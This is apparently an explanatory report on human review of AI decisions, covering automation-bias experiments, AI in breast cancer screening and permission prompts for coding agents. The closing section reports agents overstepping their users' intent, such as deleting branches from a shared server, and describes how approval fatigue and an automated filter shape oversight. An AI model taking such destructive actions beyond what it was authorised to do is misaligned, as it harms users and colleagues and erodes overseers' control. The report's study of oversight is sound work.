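Experiments can also show why reviewers fail to catch errors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays, and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting the category, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

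When the AI's suggestion was right, all groups of radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right only 19.8% of the time and the very experienced ones 45.5%. These results can be used directly in the break-even formula, where a correct choice after a wrong suggestion counts as a caught error and a wrong choice after a correct suggestion counts as a false override.

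| Radiologists | Catch rate | False override rate | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |

Even the very experienced radiologists would have improved on the AI only if it was wrong in more than 28% of cases. This figure is too harsh a measure of radiologists in general, because the experiment counted choosing a neighbouring category on the scale as an error, and such a small disagreement may not change the patient's care. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated. The difference between the groups is more informative. Experience more than doubled the share of errors caught, but the most experienced group still missed over half of them.

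Dratsch and colleagues compared right advice with wrong advice, so we can't tell from their study how well the radiologists would have done with no advice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a more recent experiment in which ten readers examined the same mammograms first without AI and six weeks later with a commercial AI. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers found 71% without it but only 39% with it. They were better at ignoring its false alarms. On healthy images that the AI had wrongly marked, they correctly gave the all-clear 39% of the time with its help, compared with 21% without.

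The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, the rate at which readers fixed their gaze on points in the image fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, a small change compared with the large change in results. Some readers may therefore have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. If so, telling them to look longer would not help much.

False alarms can still mislead people who lack experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a small experiment with nine readers of brain scans. Among scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when they read them without AI, but only 23% when they saw the alarm. Very experienced readers rated the same share as unremarkable with and without AI. Experience seems to protect people better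 against a false alarm, which they can inspect and dismiss, than against an alarm the AI fails to raise.

### Judging first, then seeing the AI

A popular remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, because it forces people to think about the case themselves. The AI's answer should then serve as a second opinion instead of a starting point that reviewers stay close to.

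In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 48 participants. They describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

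The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. They then deliberately lowered its accuracy to 90% on the first ten recordings, 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that and zero on the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

The participants' final accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. At the start, they did worse than the AI, so their involvement reduced accuracy. Later they did better than the failing AI but worse than participants had done on the same recordings before seeing its answers. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight succeeds if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. The participants didn't beat the AI while it was good, and they did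 worse than people alone once it had deteriorated.

The AI was wrong about all of the last ten recordings, so accuracy on them equals the catch rate. It was 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first and 52% for those who judged first. With 24 people in each group, this gap is too uncertain to prove that judging first does harm, but there was no sign of the expected benefit.

The reason seems to be that people gave up correct answers. Among those who judged first, initial answers did not become less accurate over the session, but confidence in them fell, and it fell sooner than trust in the AI. Their own judgement was good evidence against the AI, but many treated each disagreement as evidence against themselves. The 96% figure may have encouraged this. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and even when the researchers asked directly about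 changes, only 18 said they had noticed any.

A real AI would rarely go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a doctor would normally know more about the patient than a heart sound and a few basic details. The trial also gave no training in overseeing a failing system. Judging first might therefore still work elsewhere, and it may help doctors keep their skills even if it doesn't improve today's diagnoses. But a hospital should not assume that an extra click before the AI's answer appears will make its reviewers effective. A running count of disagreements between doctors and the AI would probably have exposed this failure much faster than any individual participant did.

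### Reviewers who discount good advice

People can accept too little of an AI's advice as well as too much. Agarwal and colleagues hired 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen. They measured accuracy by comparing each assessment with the combined view of five experienced specialists. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

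The radiologists moved their estimates closer to the AI's when they saw its predictions. This helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and hurt when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues found that a combination of two mistakes best explained this pattern.

One mistake was to give the AI too little weight. The researchers described a radiologist's belief in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Evidence for the disease raises this number and evidence against it lowers it. Their estimate for the typical radiologist was roughly:

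log-odds after seeing the AI = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × strength of the AI's evidence

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 both to their own evidence and to whatever the AI's evidence added to it. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of that weight.

The other mistake was to count the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow on an X-ray puts the probability at 30%. The AI detects the same shadow and also estimates 30%. If its estimate is based only on that shadow, it adds no new information, and the radiologist should stay at 30%. But 30% is well above the usual 10%, so a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent counts it as further evidence of disease. With the weights above, the radiologist's estimate rises to about 40%.

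This helps reconcile the experiment with those on automation bias. A radiologist can give the AI too little weight overall and still follow it when it is wrong. Reviewers lack a reliable way to tell which outputs to trust.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The AI would take the cases it is confident about, and radiologists would take many of the uncertain ones. This agrees with the break-even formula, because it keeps people from reviewing the outputs they are most likely to make worse. However, a hospital could find the lack of human review hard to defend if the AI made a confident mistake. Better training could change the conclusion, since the researchers calculate that many more patients would benefit from a radiologist with AI if radiologists combined the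 evidence correctly.

### Whether a better AI makes people careless

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argued that improving an AI can make the combined result worse, because people stop trying. In his mathematical model, a recruiter can either accept the AI's recommendation or make the effort to check the application, which always gives the right answer. A recruiter who dislikes that effort as much as a 10% chance of being wrong will check the application if the AI's recommendation is 85% likely to be right, but not if it is 95% likely. The first decision will be right, and the second will be wrong 5% of the time. A more precise AI leaves more applications unchecked, so it can lower overall accuracy.

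To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge whether job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. Each recruiter judged 44 applications. Dell'Acqua had built these from an international survey that measured mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI. Others had one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and they knew which kind they had.

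Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI. They also did better on a ten-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but the difference in how often their decisions were correct was not statistically significant. The advantage of the weaker AI came mostly from experienced recruiters, who were more willing to depart from its advice. This willingness hurt their performance when the AI was perfect.

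Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, shows why it would be a mistake to take this as a reason to give people worse AI, as some readers have. From the paper's regression results, Collins estimates that recruiters made the right decision 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the weaker AI and 74% with the stronger one. The stronger AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own. By the formula above, the recruiters must have overridden at least one in eight of its correct recommendations, so they were too willing to intervene rather than inattentive.

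Another assumption of the model is that a person who makes an effort gets the right answer, but these recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they worked alone, so keeping them alert was worth much less than the model implies. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, partly because the descriptions of the two AIs differed only slightly, but finds the results on time and effort more believable. The experiment is best read as evidence that people check a better AI less, which is a problem wherever their checks are good.

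Equal treatment of men and women matters in recruitment as well as accuracy, and people and AI together can do better on it than either alone. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company. Its recruiters could look at a list of candidates from an AI before searching the database themselves, or skip the list. Recruiters who worked without the AI treated men and women more equally than the AI did, and those who looked at its list and then searched themselves treated them most equally. This kind of synergy arose in a process where recruiters added their own candidates instead of only accepting or rejecting the AI's. The recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to the type of job, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the result.

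### Rare errors and the slow loss of skill

These experiments leave out much of what makes a reviewer's job difficult. Machine errors are common in them, because researchers need enough errors to study. In the mammogram experiment of Dratsch and colleagues, the AI was wrong in 30% of the main cases. Disease is often common too. Half of the heart sounds were abnormal, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of mammograms in which half of the women had cancer, to study how such a high rate affects radiologists.

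If an AI is wrong once in 100 cases, about two-thirds of the participants in a 40-case experiment will never see an error. To observe 100 errors, researchers would need 10,000 cases. The large trials of breast cancer screening come closer to these conditions, but most experiments do not try to. Those experiments probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in the real job, where a reviewer might go for days without finding an error. However, a real reviewer can often ask a colleague, phone the customer or order another test, and has more to lose from a mistake than a volunteer.

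Average accuracy is also a poor measure of the value of a person who is there for emergencies. Suppose a faulty update makes the insurer's AI start refusing every claim from one town. A handler who notices within an hour may prevent more harm than years of their slightly worse routine decisions would cause. In an experiment without such a failure, the handler would appear only as a source of errors. The heart-sound trial did include a breakdown, and its results are not encouraging, but it tested only one sudden failure in a single session.

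An experiment that lasts an hour also cannot show how years of working with AI affect a person's skill. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators who only monitor would lose the ability to take over. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at several centres. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of examinations done without AI after they had got used to working with it.

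That would be a serious loss, but critics have raised good objections. Patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many have growths to find. The number of growths found per examination also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled. Margondai and colleagues consider the evidence from aviation stronger. Pilots who rely on automation mostly keep their ability to fly by hand, but they become worse at keeping track of the situation and working out what has gone wrong, the skills a reviewer needs most.

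Not every tool has this effect. Reviews covering dozens of classroom studies found that pupils who used calculators became better at solving problems. AI may be different because it can do the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, but researchers have not yet established that its effect is different.

This possibility matters for any organisation that justifies its reviewers by their performance. If the insurer's handlers now catch 50% of the AI's errors and wrongly change 2% of its correct decisions, they are worth keeping as long as the AI is wrong more than 3.8% of the time. If a few years of routine approval halve their catch rate, the AI would have to be wrong more than 7.4% of the time to justify keeping them, and by then it will probably have improved. The insurer can check for this decline by having handlers settle a random sample of claims without AI every month and comparing the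 results over the years.

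## Breast cancer screening with AI

Researchers have studied AI in everyday breast cancer screening rather than in short experiments. The studies cover hundreds of thousands of women at routine appointments, where roughly 6 in 1,000 turn out to have cancer. Several also examined what happens when fewer people read the scans.

### Double reading and how to measure it

In most European programmes, two readers examine every mammogram independently. If both consider it normal, the woman gets the all-clear. If either sees something suspicious, the scan usually goes to a discussion, called consensus or arbitration, where at least two readers decide whether to recall her for more tests. Practice varies between countries and hospitals. In Germany, a head radiologist joins the two original readers, while some British centres discuss only the scans on which the readers disagree.

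The second reader is there for performance, because two people overlook different cancers. A Danish study, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, looked back at 257,671 mammograms taken between 2014 and 2018. The first reader alone found 63.7% of the cancers, and double reading found 73.9% with almost the same share of false alarms. The drawback is that scarce specialists spend most of their reading time on healthy women. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) reports that the UK has 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs.

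Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women and recalls 200 of them, of whom 50 have cancer. Another 15 women get the all-clear but learn that they have cancer before their next appointment. Researchers would describe the programme with five measures:

- **Detection rate.** Screening found 50 cancers in 10,000 women, or 5 per 1,000.
- **Recall rate.** The programme recalled 200 women, or 2%.
- **Interval cancers.** These are the 15 cancers that came to light between a normal result and the next screening, or 1.5 per 1,000.
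- **Sensitivity.** Screening found 50 of the 65 cancers, or 77%.
- **Specificity.** The programme correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer and recalled the other 150 unnecessarily.

A higher detection rate does not always benefit women. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding one of these leads to unnecessary treatment, a problem known as overdiagnosis. A fall in interval cancers is better evidence of benefit, but researchers have to wait two or three years to count them. Even perfect reading of the scans would not prevent them all, since some tumours grow after the scan.

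### Adding AI while keeping both readers

Germany's PRAIM study kept all its human readers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used AI software with 201,079 women whose radiologists did not use it. The software tagged the least suspicious scans, more than half of the total, as "normal". Radiologists judged each scan themselves, and a "safety net" alert appeared only if they cleared one that the software had rated highly suspicious.

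After adjustment for differences between the groups, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was about the same. The safety net accounted for many of the extra cancers. Radiologists saw 2,233 of its alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Judging first had brought no benefit in the heart-sound trial, but the AI in that trial was failing. PRAIM's alerts came from a working system and interrupted fewer than 1% of readings.

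The scans tagged "normal" are more relevant to whether radiologists need to read every scan. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women with such scans, and 20 of them, about 1 in 95, had cancer. Among women recalled after a safety-net alert, more than 1 in 3 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" scans, human reading would have fallen by 56.7%. Compared with screening without AI, the recall rate would have been 15% lower and the detection rate 16.7% higher. In the actual study, the detection rate was 17.6% higher.

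That calculation may understate what attentive radiologists can find. Radiologists using the AI software spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on one without a tag. They found 20 cancers in 154,891 "normal" scans, whereas colleagues working without the software found 25 in 107,164, almost twice the rate. Automation bias could explain the gap, but so could chance or the way radiologists used the software. They decided scan by scan whether to use it, and some used it mainly for "normal" scans. The researchers corrected their main results for this habit, but random assignment would have been more reliable. Some of the researchers also worked for Vara, which makes the software.

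More than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and sometimes never does. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2. Until the researchers count interval cancers, it will be unclear how many of these women benefited.

The Scottish GEMINI study tried a similar safety net and estimated how much work AI could save. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) followed 10,889 women through ordinary double reading, which found 106 cancers. The AI then flagged 1,345 scans that the readers had cleared. People looked at these again, usually for less than 30 seconds, and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. Readers had already discussed four of those 11 women's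 scans in arbitration and decided they were normal.

To offset the extra work, the researchers simulated a process in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a scan was normal. Together with the safety net, this would have cut human readings by up to 31% and raised detection by 10%, with no increase in recalls. The simulation assumed that first readers would be just as careful if they knew that only a machine would check their work.

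### Replacing the second reader

Two British studies tested a Google system as a full replacement for the second reader. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used old mammograms from about 46,000 women at two London centres. They kept the first reader's original verdict, replaced the second reader's with the AI's, and had 22 readers carry out the arbitrations. This was about as accurate as using two human readers, with a sensitivity of 49.2% compared with 48.0% and a specificity of 96.8% compared with 96.5%. Arbitrations rose by about half, but the researchers estimated that total reading time would still fall by 40%.

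Both sensitivity figures look poor because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including at the next screening. This let them check whether AI could find cancers earlier. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI flagged 32% of the future interval cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%, so most of the advantage disappeared.

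The arbitrators had overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. They often had good reason for doubt, although this resembles the under-use of good advice seen in the chest X-ray experiment. In 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's position was known, the AI had marked the wrong place. The arbitrators also correctly overruled it on 2,307 women without cancer, avoiding about 25 unnecessary recalls for every cancer they dismissed. By the break-even formula, their involvement was worthwhile unless finding a cancer later is more than about 25 times as bad as an unnecessary recall.

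The second study compared the AI with the first reader on 115,973 old mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI detected 54% of the cancers that appeared within 39 months and the first reader detected 44%, though the AI's specificity was slightly lower. The AI's sensitivity would have been 91% if the researchers had counted only cancers found at the original screening, so these figures depend heavily on the length of follow-up.

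Kelly and colleagues then ran the AI in the background at 12 London screening sites, without affecting patients' care. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set its threshold using scans from 2016, and by 2023 the X-ray machines, the patients and the readers' habits had changed. They noticed the problem after about two weeks and raised the threshold, which lowered the AI's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%.

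Sweden's MASAI trial gives the best evidence for removing a reader, because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI and followed them long enough to count interval cancers. It enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading. For the others, an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports 109,692 readings without AI and 61,248 with it, a reduction of 44%.

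*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports the trial's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial aimed to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported reading is not worse than reading without AI by more than a margin fixed in advance, here 20%. The data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so AI-supported reading narrowly met this standard, but the trial did not prove that it prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

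The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because the calculation counts every cancer found at screening as a success, including any that might never have caused harm. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, gives MASAI's detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have appeared at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have mattered. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer larger than two centimetres (38 compared with 48), which is encouraging, but the trial did not formally test these differences.

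Jessie Gommers, the first author, told ScienceBlog that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI. The trial could not have supported replacing them, since at least one radiologist read every scan.

### Leaving low-risk scans unread

AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further and tested a method that took humans out of the loop for 64% of scans. The AI again scored scans from 1 to 10, but those that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without any radiologist looking at them. Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. The trial applied both this method and standard double reading to the same 31,301 women, so standard reading could still detect cancers that the AI method missed.

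OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI method needed 22,768 human readings instead of 62,602, a reduction of 63.6%. It found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for double reading, but led to about 220 more recalls. The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of about 15%, which exceeded the trial's non-inferiority margin of 5%.

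The rise in recalls came from ordinary digital mammograms. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that their recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points and their detection rate by 1.6 per 1,000. Both rates stayed about the same for tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image of the breast.

Standard reading found 24 cancers that the AI method missed. Eleven of these were on the 19,917 scans that nobody read under the AI method, or about one per 1,800 scans, and nine of the 11 were on tomosynthesis scans. The other 13, more than half, were on scans that two radiologists had read with the AI's help.

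AITIC couldn't compare interval cancers under the two methods. Any woman with a suspicious result from either method could go on to further tests, so no group of women depended on the AI method alone.

### AI as the only initial reader

In 2021 and 2022, the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested an even larger reduction. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports that two radiologists and an AI independently read the scans of 55,581 women. Based on these readings, one radiologist with the AI would have found 261 cancers, two radiologists 250 and the AI alone 246. The AI alone would also have recalled 47% fewer women than the two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*.

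Whenever any of the three readers flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The study therefore tested whether an AI could choose which scans people should look at, so "AI alone" is a misleading description of this result. The researchers did not check for cancers among women whom all three readers had cleared, so the study couldn't measure sensitivity.

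The table shows where each study kept people involved. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculated a combined detection figure for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, but advised readers not to use it because the studies asked different questions.

| Study | Who reads scans the AI rates as low-risk | Human reading removed | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
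| PRAIM | Two radiologists | None | Not yet counted |
| GEMINI | One reader (simulated) | Up to 31% | Not yet counted |
| Warren and colleagues | One reader | About 40% of reading time | Counted from past records |
| MASAI | One radiologist | 44% | Counted in a randomised trial |
| AITIC | Nobody | 63.6% | Could not be compared |
| ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone | Nobody | All initial reading | Not counted |

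In all of these studies, people made the final decision to recall a woman. MASAI supports replacing one of the two readers with AI on most scans, at least when the AI and the screening programme are similar to those it tested. AITIC and PRAIM suggest that the least suspicious scans may not need a human reader, but neither has shown how leaving those scans to AI alone would affect interval cancers. None of the trials let an AI decide on every scan alone and then followed the women to see who developed cancer.

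The Danish study tested that arrangement on old scans. The AI alone found 58.7% to 63.7% of the cancers, depending on its threshold, which roughly matched the first reader but was clearly worse than double reading. However, it flagged 19% to 25% of the future interval cancers, compared with 7% for the first reader. Adding an AI to a radiologist has worked so well because the two have different strengths.

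Newer systems may do better, though progress has been uneven. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one AI. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% with the older version. Both versions gave their highest score to about 45% of interval cancers.

### Why a radiologist has to be there

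In the United States, federal regulations under the Mammography Quality Standards Act require a licensed doctor with special training to interpret mammograms. Before qualifying, the doctor must have read at least 240 examinations under supervision within six months, and afterwards must read at least 960 every two years. The written report must name the doctor who interpreted the scan. An AI cannot meet these conditions however few cancers it misses, so an American clinic could not copy AITIC by leaving scans without a doctor reading them.

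American clinics also have less to gain from the European results, because they usually have only one radiologist read each scan, so there is no second reader to replace. The Korean study, AI-STREAM, is a better guide for them. It found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women when a single radiologist used AI and 5.01 when the radiologist worked alone, with no significant change in recalls.

European rules generally require more people but are more open to change. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that European guidelines recommend double reading to achieve high sensitivity, and that many countries struggle to find enough radiologists for it. Germany's binding national guideline requires two readers, and the British programme specifies that both must be human. These rules are justified mainly by performance, so good evidence about AI is a reason to revise them. The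 Capital Region of Denmark already uses AI routinely, and de Vries and colleagues report that its reading workload fell by 33.5% and its recall rate by 20.5%.

Radiologists' societies have been cautious about letting AI work alone. In 2020, before any of the trials described here had reported, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the US Food and Drug Administration that regulators could not yet ensure the safety of autonomous AI in radiology without stricter testing and monitoring. *ESR Essentials* (2025), the practice recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging, acknowledges how accurate AI has become, citing a system that by itself did better than 61% of 101 radiologists in reading tests. It also notes that AI's lead disappears when researchers compare it with radiologists' decisions in real screening. Radiologists have an interest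 in keeping their work, but that comparison is a good reason to be careful with laboratory results.

Legal liability gives hospitals another reason to keep a radiologist, and it affects how the radiologist behaves. In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to imagine being jurors in a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had detected the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. In the brain-bleed case, the share siding with the patient rose from half to nearly three-quarters. Telling participants how often the AI made mistakes could soften these judgements.

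The scan, the radiologist's mistake and the harm were the same in each version, so the difference in blame came from the AI's verdict. Mock jurors who read a short description may judge differently from a real jury that hears experts and deliberates, and neither case involved a mammogram. But a radiologist who expects this reaction has a reason to recall any woman the AI flags, even when the flag looks wrong. The London arbitrators, who worked with old scans and faced no risk of being sued, rejected 2,307 false alarms. If fear of liability made radiologists accept more of them, hospitals would still have someone to blame but would lose much of the accuracy that person adds.

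### Whether to remove the last reader

Hill and Roadevin make an economic case for removing both initial readers. They simulated 100,000 British women from the age of 50, using accuracy figures from ScreenTrustCAD. Compared with standard double reading, AI alone saved £160 per woman over her lifetime, and one reader with AI saved £31. Deaths from breast cancer fell from 1,545 with double reading to 1,535 with AI alone and 1,506 with one reader and AI. AI alone was the best value by the NHS's usual standard of paying about £20,000 for an extra year of life in good health.

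In the model, keeping one reader rather than using AI alone would cost about £12.8 million more for the 100,000 women and prevent 29 more deaths, or roughly £440,000 per death prevented. A health service could reasonably decide to spend that money elsewhere, but patients might disagree. The estimated effect of AI alone on health is also very uncertain, and a small loss is consistent with the data. The accuracy figures come from a study in which radiologists discussed every scan that the AI flagged, so the figures do not justify removing people from that step.

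A stronger argument for leaving low-risk scans unread is that radiologists find so few cancers in them. In PRAIM, radiologists recalled 95 women for each cancer they found on a scan tagged "normal", and each of those women had to wait for further tests. Radiologists could instead spend this time on women with symptoms or on scans that the AI flags as suspicious. In a country without enough radiologists to read every scan twice, women may have to wait longer for an appointment if AI is not used.

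The main argument against leaving the scans that AI clears unread by humans is that a failure could go unnoticed. At the London sites, the AI recalled too many women, and staff could see this within weeks because people were reading the same scans. If an AI recalled too few women and nobody read the scans it cleared, the error would be harder to detect because the missed cancers would emerge gradually over the following years. By then, the same fault could have affected every hospital that used the system, whereas a careless radiologist affects only the scans they read.

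Having people read a random sample of the cleared scans is a weaker safeguard here than for the insurer. At AITIC's rate of one cancer in about 1,800 unread scans, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. A hospital would have to read about 18,000 to expect ten cancers. It could detect problems earlier by tracking weekly changes in the AI's scores and recall rate, especially after a new X-ray machine or a software update, and by regularly testing the AI on old scans with known cancers. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the AITIC researchers also want automatic image quality checks and continuous monitoring before any hospital adopts their method.

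Some scans would still need human readers. The Google system excluded 8.7% of the women in the London arbitration study, for reasons such as breast implants, and the Scottish system could not read roughly 10% of examinations. Radiologists would also have fewer ordinary scans to practise on, which raises Bainbridge's concern about fading skills. Public acceptance also matters. De Vries and colleagues designed GEMINI around the preferences of screening patients and staff, with AI supporting human decisions instead of replacing them.

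Screening programmes should decide separately whether a person reads the low-risk scans and whether a person makes the decision on suspicious ones. Radiologists are useful for suspicious scans because they prevent many unnecessary recalls. To test whether they are needed for low-risk scans, a randomised trial could leave those scans unread by radiologists in one group and count interval cancers in both groups. The trial would have to be larger than MASAI, which included almost 106,000 women but could not rule out an 18% increase in interval cancers. Britain's planned EDITH trial, with nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, shows that screening research on that scale is possible.

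## Approving the actions of coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software by working through a task in steps. A developer types a request, such as "fix the bug that charges some customers twice", and the agent searches the project's files, edits them, runs tests and tries again if the tests fail. As it works, it issues commands, which are text instructions that the computer carries out immediately. A command can install a library, send files to another machine or delete a database.

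A coding agent may ask its user for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day while the user is trying to get something else done, whereas a radiologist in a screening programme makes one decision per scan, and reading scans is the radiologist's job.

### How a permission prompt works

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally stopped and waited for the user before it ran a command or changed a file. A permission prompt showed what the agent was about to do, and the user could approve it, refuse it or tell the software not to ask again about actions of that kind. This kept the user in the loop for every such action. The reason was performance, since the user was supposed to stop harmful actions before they took effect.

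Agents sometimes go further than their users want. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from earlier in 2026, gives examples adapted from the company's records. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of the code. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, but the agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. Both actions looked like sensible steps towards the request, so a user reviewing them would have to compare each command with what they had meant, which takes more thought than spotting an alarming command.

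The stakes also vary from one approval prompt to the next. Developers can usually undo a bad edit to a project file because version control keeps earlier versions, but they may not be able to recover the live database that customers depend on if an agent deletes it.

### Approval fatigue

Users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The earlier article put the figure at 93%. Anthropic attributes these rates partly to approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve.

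A high approval rate does not by itself prove that users are inattentive, since most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve them too. Anthropic therefore compares permission prompts with the plans Claude Code can present before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of prompts, so they do push back when they have something substantial to consider. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, whereas a command that runs the tests leaves little to disagree with. The gap therefore reflects what users were judging as well as how carefully they judged it.

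Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts were failing. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were very broad. Some let the agent run any Python program, which Anthropic considers practically the same as letting it run anything. At some point, 62% of users had either skipped the prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the instructions that control the computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

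Adding more approval prompts to make an agent safer may therefore leave fewer people in the loop. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the permission checks entirely.

### An automated check in place of the user

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In late October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. In auto mode, a separate AI model takes over most of the user's approvals. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

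1. The agent may read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without any check.
2. Most other actions, such as running commands or changing files elsewhere, go to a fast filter that leans towards blocking.
3. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons at more length about what the action would do and whether the user authorised it.
4. If the model still objects, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user.

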